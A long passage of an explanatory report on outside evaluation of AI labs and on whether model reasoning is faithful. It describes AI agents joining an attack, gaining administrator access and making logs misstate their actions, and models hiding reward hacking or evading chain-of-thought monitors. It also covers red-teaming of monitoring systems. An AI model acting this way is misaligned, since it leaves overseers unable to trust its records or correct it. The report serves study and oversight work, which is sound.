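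OpenAI originally offered two days and about 285 transcripts, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators questioned this selection, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied almost 1,200 transcripts from a simpler, broader search. The investigators then found that they had mistaken one agent's name, which kept appearing in the agents' messages, for a stage of a joint project. They also picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. From this they estimated that they had covered well over 95% of the relevant agents' activity on the main message board, and that the surviving transcripts contained a bit over 90% of it. Without the second and third visits, they would have had to trust OpenAI's selection.

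The investigators couldn't make up for the missing model in the same way. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The lender's engineer could rescore a file without the closed card, but the investigators couldn't rerun an agent with a solvable exercise to see whether it would still have joined the attack. They could describe the agents' stated reasons but couldn't test them on the main model.

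### Using AI to investigate AI

The three investigators had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (fragments of words) long. They couldn't read them all, so they gave most of the reading to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from the company. The model wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which they could only partly check.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also been the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another copy review the case, it suggested that the first copy might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents had approved the action. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them but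 couldn't rule it out.

The records weren't fully reliable, because in at least 7% of the transcripts agents had made part of the log misstate what they had done. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to find. According to its list of publications, METR has since argued that companies should protect the tools that record what AI systems do as carefully as critical security systems. Traceability depends on logs that the system can't rewrite. The lender would have the same problem if its formula could edit the number of store cards in its own log.

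### How readers judged the investigation

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. Citing its intellectual property, OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

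A statement on the first page says that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. This gives readers some protection, because they know roughly what is missing and have the investigators' word that it wouldn't change the outcome, but they can't judge that for themselves. Still, by Mowshowitz's account, thirty passages were more than OpenAI's own report offered.

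The investigators thought the exercise set an excellent precedent. They praised OpenAI for bringing them in early and answering their questions openly, but said they were less sure of their findings than they would be for a simpler incident. METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but the investigators still felt some pressure. They wrote that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions.

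Critics called the team too small and the questions too narrow. Some said nobody in another industry would call a report independent if the company could cut parts of it and decide whether to invite its authors back. They wanted something closer to an air-crash inquiry, with a legal right to the evidence. Few critics blamed the investigators, who had disclosed most of the limits themselves.

OpenAI later told Reuters that it doesn't seek to approve whole reports. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, it usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say so if it has made large cuts. The investigation broadly followed that practice.

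The agreement's biggest drawback was probably its limited scope. At Black Hat, a security conference, OpenAI described warning signs from before the attack. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. OpenAI also told the investigators that a model first gained administrator access to one of the company's internal systems on 26 June, almost two weeks before the exercises that led to the attack. METR had no mandate to examine the events in May or to check whether the June episode really was the first. The public therefore has an outside account of what the agents did in July, but not of why OpenAI failed to stop them sooner.

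### Separating conclusions from evidence

METR had already tried a more formal arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which took part in a pilot assessment of whether AI agents inside the companies might act against them. Wiblin (2026), in *Landmark new METR report*, describes the question as what an unreleased AI could get away with. METR published the assessment in May as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which divides the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

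The companies let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and review other non-public evidence. METR then wrote a private report for each company. According to METR's posts in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR made public, but had no editorial control over the public report. METR also said that no company had removed anything important to the report's conclusions without the report saying so.

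This is a reasonable way to divide the decision. The evaluator controls the conclusion, the company controls its secrets, and readers learn whether the two have come into conflict. It works less well when the finding is itself a trade secret. Suppose an auditor discovers that the lender deducts 3 points for living in certain neighbourhoods. The lender could truthfully call this a trade secret. If the auditor can say only that it has "concerns about one input", the refused applicant won't know what to complain about.

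Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that this overlap has caused arguments. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the subsequent negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside them could take their secrets to a rival. Ideas included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

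The companies' demands may have softened quickly. Stan writes that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't describe all its work with evaluators, since those it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. But it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work, which restricts the evaluators with the least reputation to protect them.

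### Just under a factor of two

A dispute over how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research shows how much the choice of words and evidence can matter. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic said the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

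The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could just as well have taken it to mean 1.3. Only someone with the private figures could see how close the company was to the threshold, so readers needed the outside review to correct that impression.

In November, the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic to explain the heavy redactions in METR's published review. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied in a letter dated 4 December. Anthropic broadly agreed with METR, which had found that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. METR attributed most of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, to the use of AI in research. But Anthropic refused to give the committee the unredacted review because the missing details were commercially sensitive and could speed up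 other developers.

White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The concern about other developers isn't only commercial, because a company that wants the industry to slow down has a reason not to publish advice on going faster. That is a weaker reason for refusing a parliamentary committee, which could read the material in confidence. Double-blind evaluation wouldn't settle the dispute, which is about who may see the evidence after the test.

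### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for long periods, with access similar to an employee's. There is some evidence that they find problems this way. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, involving someone from Redwood Research, also revealed new weaknesses. An evaluator who could only query a public chatbot could not have tested these systems.

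In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive this kind of access. Anthropic said it wanted to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR will publish its results and that Anthropic can't veto its conclusions. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, so its earlier promise of no editorial control has limits.

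Evaluators had set out their own conditions the month before. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI, published a letter signed by dozens of people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The forum asked for evaluators to have the same access as a company's internal assessors, a direct line to the board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). It also asked each company to admit several evaluators with different specialities. The forum's members would gain work and influence from these terms, but a group seeking a monopoly wouldn't ask companies to admit several evaluators.

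In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has only the authority over Anthropic that Anthropic chooses to give it, and that Anthropic can take this authority back. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff for the job and is too close to the people it would be checking. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to step aside.

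The comparison with banks is the weakest part of Amodei's case, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor the way an AI developer can dismiss an outside evaluator. The other criticisms are harder to act on. Few people know how to evaluate a frontier model, and many who do have worked or lived with people who build such models. METR, at least, isn't short of money. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

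Other evaluators do depend on fees. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators, and that it said when announcing the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. Companies can also decide whom to admit, so even an honest, skilled evaluator that is free to publish may be able to tell the public little about a company that prefers to invite someone else. In September, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing.

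### Three dismissals

Outside evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. On 9 October, four days before the Reuters report, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals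 had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can have a duty to speak to an evaluator and still pass on something the company had a right to protect. But OpenAI ran the investigation and decided the penalty, so outsiders have little evidence beyond the two sides' statements.

The dismissals could affect evaluators whichever side is right. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident relied on researchers to explain how OpenAI had assembled the transcripts, and learned from several of them that the models generally tended to set up improvised message boards. Employees who aren't sure which conversations could get them fired will probably volunteer less information, and an evaluator may never find out what they left out. A written agreement on what staff may tell an evaluator would help, particularly if someone outside the company judged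 alleged breaches.

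## Are the reasons a model gives its real reasons?

Even an evaluator with complete access and employees willing to talk can reach the wrong conclusions if the records are misleading. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident inferred the agents' goals largely from the agents' own written reasoning. The refused applicant similarly relies on the lender's letter. In both cases, the explanation can sound convincing and still be wrong about what produced the result.

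### A biased model with an innocent explanation

Suppose the lender secretly takes 3 points off the score of anyone who lives in certain neighbourhoods. When a consumer group asks how it makes decisions, the lender gives them the usual formula, with three inputs and a passing score of 20. Say 10% of applicants live in those neighbourhoods, and one in five of them would score at least 20 but less than 23 without the penalty. The formula then correctly predicts 98% of the lender's decisions, and the other 2% are the applicants it refused because of where they live.

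In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji and colleagues showed that a dishonest company could produce explanations like this on purpose. They searched for simple rules that agreed with most of a biased model's decisions but looked fairer than the model was, and found them for models trained on data about incomes and about reoffending. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, since the few decisions it gets wrong may be the ones that matter.

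In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues (2020) built discriminatory models that misled two popular explanation tools. The tools estimate how much each factor matters from a model's responses to many altered cases. Some of these cases describe people who couldn't exist, so a model can treat them fairly while discriminating against real applicants. The researchers' models decided real cases by race or sex alone, but the tools often ranked a harmless factor as the most important.

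Neither paper documents a company doing this. They are mainly a warning about audits that rely on explanations of a model the company controls. An auditor could still catch the lender by comparing refusal rates for similar applicants from different neighbourhoods, because the penalty changes the lender's decisions even if the explanation omits it.

### The hint test

Researchers may still need outside tools to explain a language model that writes out its reasoning, because the model performs far more calculations than appear in its text, and nothing guarantees that the text includes the ones that mattered. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) uses a common test for this. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

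faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers the hint changed

For example, the lender might ask a language model for a second opinion on a borderline application and get a recommendation to approve it. If the lender then adds a note that the branch manager expects a refusal, the model might recommend refusal instead. If its reasoning discusses only the applicant's three store cards, it leaves out the note that changed the recommendation, even though every sentence in it may be true.

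Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added misleading cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, to difficult reasoning questions. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested models trained to reason at length. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a more detailed explanation isn't necessarily more faithful.

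Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. The hints influenced 10,276 of them. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted a model's rate better than its size did.

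The rate also depended on the hint, and was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for hints that invited the model to agree with someone's opinion. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A developer that tested only harmful hints would greatly overestimate how often that model acknowledges hints.

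Researchers can also disagree about what counts as acknowledging a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall acknowledgment rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints based on someone's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the choice of method is unlikely to explain a gap of 50 points.

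Young also ran a keyword search, which found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Keyword searches are crude, since they can count a mention of a hint as an acknowledgement that it mattered. But the gap is large enough that someone who sees only the answer probably gets a much less complete account than a developer who can read the reasoning.

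### Penalising the text instead of the shortcut

If a developer finds cheating in a model's reasoning and trains the model not to write about it, the model can learn to mention its shortcuts less often without taking fewer of them. Suppose the model earns 8 points for doing a programming task properly and 10 for a shortcut that fools the automatic tests. The developer then subtracts 5 points whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. A mentioned shortcut now earns 5 points, less than honest work, but an unmentioned one still earns 10.

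Google saw something like this when it accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The penalty affected a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The details come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

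During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. Anyone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the model was behaving better. The share of shortcuts that the model took silently also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts grew by 26%, say from 100 to 126, the number taken silently rose from about 11 to about 46.

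In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the reward, the model wrote about shortcuts roughly as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop writing about them, although it comes from one small training run.

The result supports OpenAI's argument that reasoning polished for users would be less useful as a warning. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts rather than embarrassing remarks, but rewarding reasoning that users like would create the same problem, because the model could earn the reward by changing what it writes without changing what it does.

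Leaving the reasoning text alone doesn't guarantee its truthfulness either. Chen and colleagues found that rewarding a model only for its results made its reasoning slightly more faithful at first, but then the improvement levelled off. When this training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites another study in which rewarding only correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. The effect probably depends on the model and the tasks.

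### How readable GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) warned that the model was "less likely to include incriminating information" in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card calls this a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, meaning how well someone can detect a model's misbehaviour by watching it.

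To measure this, OpenAI had a second model read Astra's reasoning and answer a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer or whether it had cheated on a programming task. The score combines two rates:

score = share of real cases the monitor catches × share of innocent cases it clears

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears none of the honest work.

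Astra scored lower than Sol mainly because it wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length. Longer reasoning generally gave the monitor more evidence, whereas Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer. Both can be true because a model may write more on the questions where it doesn't mention a hint, even if asking it to reason for longer makes it reveal more overall.

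In two of the tests, Astra's reasoning remained less informative even when it was long. One of these tests used health questions and made a change to the prompt that shifted the model's answers. Astra's reasoning often gave what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale" instead of mentioning the change. But its final answers cited the change more often than Sol's did, so in this test users may have received a better account than before, even though developers reading the reasoning received a worse one.

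Astra also used milder language about its shortcuts. On programming tasks that were impossible to complete within the rules, Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code cleanup. OpenAI doesn't think this is necessarily deliberate.

Astra is also much better at following instructions about how to reason, such as OpenAI's requests to avoid certain words or write only in lower case. These requests are harmless, but a model that can control its reasoning this well might also be able to hide something in it. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own version of the test. It also measured the length, in minutes, of maths problems that the model could solve half the time without writing any reasoning.

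| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its reasoning, in texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed instructions about its reasoning (AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning (AI Security Institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. Its reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and dust floating in the air, but it still answered correctly. The reasoning text obviously played no part in finding the answer, but more plausible text could have been just as irrelevant without anyone noticing.

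The AI Security Institute found Astra's raw reasoning generally understandable, though it was more compressed than earlier models' reasoning and had more unclear phrases. The institute also found some early evidence that the reasoning becomes harder to follow in longer tasks, but it had limited time for its assessment.

OpenAI doesn't know why Astra has so much control over its reasoning. The ability grew during training, which hadn't happened with earlier models. The company is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the reasoning text, so an accident like Google's probably isn't the explanation. It is also quite confident that the model's architecture isn't responsible. Six days after the release, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked in a letter what OpenAI had done to find out whether technical changes, including "opaque recurrence", would affect oversight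 of the model. OpenAI's statement about architecture answers only part of that question, because a model can become harder to oversee without gaining control over its text.

Cheng reports that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro has even more control over its reasoning than Astra does, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the test didn't exist yet.

When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released it anyway because other tests suggested it was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. The company says it won't let monitorability fall further than some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model is well behaved. It is studying alternatives such as monitoring the model's internal calculations, but Goyal and colleagues' probes, which work this way, struggled with unfamiliar kinds of lies.

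### What imperfect reasoning can still reveal

Many researchers think that tests of faithfulness set the wrong standard. To catch cheating, a developer only needs reasoning text that tends to look different when the model cheats, even if the text isn't a complete record of the model's calculations. Von Arx and Deng of METR state this view in the title of their 2025 post, *CoT may be highly informative despite unfaithfulness*. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) say they believe their team at Google DeepMind has helped move the field away from the view that reasoning text is often unfaithful.

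The argument is strongest for hard tasks. A model can follow a hint in a multiple-choice question without mentioning it. But if a problem takes pages of working, the model has to write down the intermediate steps, and a monitor can read them. OpenAI tested this by telling Astra to secretly solve difficult maths problems while it wrote software. The problems needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output. A monitor that could see both the model's reasoning and its actions always detected the maths. However, OpenAI had told the monitor to look for irrelevant maths, an instruction that a monitor in everyday use wouldn't have.

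Which tasks count as hard also changes as models improve. According to the AI Security Institute's figures, a maths problem rated at 15 minutes would usually have been too hard for Sol without written working, but not for Astra. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would exaggerate the improvement. If the trend is real, developers will be able to rely on written reasoning for fewer and fewer tasks.

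Easy tasks can still produce useful evidence if developers distinguish between what the text mentions and what it leaves out. Suppose the branch manager's notes change the model's recommendation in 30 of 100 applications, and the model never mentions a note that made no difference. The two rates below are close to the highest and lowest that Young measured.

| Faithfulness rate | Affected, note mentioned | Affected, note not mentioned | Unaffected | Chance that a note affected an application whose reasoning doesn't mention it |
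|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 | 3 | 70 | 3 in 73, or 4% |
| 40% | 12 | 18 | 70 | 18 in 88, or 20% |

Even with the less faithful model, the lender's engineers would find 12 cases in which the note mattered. That is more than enough to reveal the problem, and they could then remove the notes from every file. The reasoning is much less useful to the applicants. Of the 30 people affected, 18 would get an explanation that gives a different reason, and they would have no way to tell that it was wrong. Reasoning text can therefore be good enough for finding faults but not for justifying a decision to the person it concerns.

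The lender can check the note's influence without relying on the text by deleting the manager's note and asking the model again. If the recommendation changes, the note probably mattered, whatever reasons the model gave. The lender should repeat the question a few times, since language models can give different answers to the same prompt. It also has to suspect the note before it can run this test, and reading the model's reasoning is one way to form that suspicion.

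For some decisions, a developer can make the working faithful by design. Young describes a method from Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a short program and a computer runs the program to get the answer. If the program is the loan formula, the applicant can see exactly how it produced her 17, but not why the model chose that formula. The method suits calculations, but not judgements that a short program can't make, such as whether an applicant's second job will last.

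## Do explanations make users' trust more accurate?

An explanation can be useful even if it leaves out what produced the answer. Suppose a language model explains its answer to a loan officer by saying that an applicant has two jobs, but the applicant's bank statement shows only one employer. The officer then knows to be careful with the answer. Explanations could therefore help people judge when to believe an AI system, and researchers have tested whether they do in many experiments.

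### More trust and better decisions

An explanation can change how much people trust a system overall, how many of its correct answers they accept and how many of its wrong answers they reject. These don't always improve together. Suppose the lender gives its officers a tool that recommends approving or refusing each application, and the tool gets 80 of every 100 applications right. The figures in this table are invented.

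| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted, out of 100 | 70 | 83 |
| Right recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 68 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 70 | 73 |

With explanations, the officers catch only five of the tool's mistakes instead of ten. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, define overreliance as the share of wrong recommendations that people accept, and here it rises from 50% to 75%. The lender might still call the explanations a success, because the officers accept 13 more recommendations and make three more correct decisions. But an officer who accepted everything unread would make 80 correct decisions, and the explanations have mostly made the officers more likely to accept recommendations,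 whether right or wrong.

People's stated trust in AI can also differ from how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the evidence for each claim in a language model's answers about research papers. Its 26 participants trusted the model less when they used the interface, but didn't rely on the model significantly less. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) had little confidence in AI and still used it heavily. They trusted human experts more but found them harder to approach.

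### How much to tell people about their grades

In an online course, learners graded one another's essays, and an algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, randomly assigned 103 learners to see different amounts of information about the adjustment. One group saw only the final grade. Another also read a short description of the adjustment, and a third read the description and saw the original grades and how the algorithm had changed them.

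Learners then rated their trust in the grading from 0 to 6. Among those whose grade was well below the one they had given themselves, average trust was 3.02 when they saw only the grade, 3.72 when they saw the description and 2.77 when they saw all the figures. The extra information did not significantly change trust among learners who got roughly the grade they expected. Kizilcec suggests that the figures either confused the disappointed learners or drew their attention back to a result that seemed unfair.

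The experiment was small, with about 17 people on average in each of its six groups, and it measured learners' trust but not whether the grades deserved it. Learners could read in the description that the algorithm corrected for bias, but they couldn't check this. From the original grades, someone could at least have noticed that one grader had been far harsher than the rest. Similarly, a letter about the lender's careful statistical methods might please the refused applicant more than one that lists her three store cards, but only the list could help her spot the closed card.

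### Working with an AI adviser

Many early experiments found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI was much more accurate than the people in these experiments. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and about 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. As with the loan officers, people could improve just by agreeing with the AI more often.

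Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words from the review or a short argument for the answer.

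On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw words highlighted to explain the recommended answer reached 88%. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence alone in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining only the recommended answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong.

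Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw that kind of explanation were about 5% more accurate. Most people could judge those reviews correctly by themselves, and participants learned after each one whether they had been right, so they may have noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and become more sceptical.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiments closest to publishing the loan formula. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that was also a simple sum. Some people could see the model's formula, which used either two or eight features of the apartment, while others saw only its estimates.

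People who saw the two-feature formula were better at predicting the model's estimates, but they didn't follow those estimates more closely, even though the model was usually more accurate than they were. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was far too high. People who could see the $350,000 figure in the formula corrected this estimate less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with prices closer to the US average had the same result, although the effect was less clear for an apartment with only two bathrooms.

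Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from noticing that the apartment was unusual. When they added a note pointing this out in their fourth experiment, the formula's harmful effect essentially disappeared. In another experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments.

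A loan officer could have the same problem. If he sees that 20 + 6 − 9 makes 17, he may be satisfied with the arithmetic and overlook the word "closed" beside one of the three cards. Highlighting that word would help him more than showing him the formula.

### When checking becomes cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues think many explanations fail because reading them takes about as much effort as doing the task. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Suppose the lender's tool is wrong about one application in five and an officer earns $50 for each mistake he catches, so a check is worth $10 to him on average. If checking takes an hour that he values at $30, he will accept the recommendation without checking. If the tool shows him the relevant line of the bank statement, the check might take two minutes, or $1 of his time, and he will probably do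 it.

To test this idea, the researchers ran five studies in which 731 people had to find the way out of a maze. An AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. In some versions it also drew its route, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to overreliance. In the largest mazes, where a suggestion with no explanation was hard to check, the route made people less likely to accept a wrong exit. Written directions such as "left, up, right" didn't help, because people still had to trace the route themselves. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, the 15 people who saw it accepted none of the wrong exits. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

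This is good evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance, but mazes make mistakes unusually easy to spot. Anyone can see when a line goes through a wall, and the explanations in this study always revealed the AI's mistake. Explanations in practice may not, since a language model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer and may leave out what led to it.

### Longer answers, sources and visible reasoning

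In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct, based on its explanations. Their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal confidence, which people couldn't see, scored about 0.75 to 0.78.

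Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answer but no better at telling whether it was right. Saying "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. The researchers then used their data to simulate a model that sounds unsure only when its internal confidence is low. This brought people's estimates of the model's accuracy closer to its actual accuracy. It didn't help them answer the multiple-choice questions, because few knew enough to find a better answer when they doubted the model's.

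This experiment used models including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate or well calibrated current models are. But the effect of length comes partly from readers, so it probably hasn't disappeared.

Sources give readers something to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people saw answers from an imaginary model called Theta, and half of the answers were wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often looked more plausible than its right ones.

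| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources increased acceptance of right answers by about 6 points and reduced acceptance of wrong ones by 10.

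Some explanations did expose mistakes by contradicting themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent.

Few of the 308 participants used the sources fully, and 189 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though people who open sources may be more careful anyway. The sources were real and relevant, which isn't always true of a chatbot's citations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points to research in which citations increased trust even when they gave an answer little support.

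The best choice also depends on how often the model is right. If people behaved as they did in this experiment, adding an explanation to the sources would lead to more correct decisions whenever the model was right more than about 57% of the time. At 90%, people would make about 74 correct decisions in 100 with sources and an explanation, and 69 with sources alone. But with the explanation, they would catch fewer of the model's mistakes. That might be acceptable for trivia but not for drug doses, where one mistake can do more harm than several correct answers do good.

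Chatbots can now also show users their reasoning, or a summary of it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how this affects trust, using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates who knew some science but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each condition had 25 participants, who each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong.

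| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

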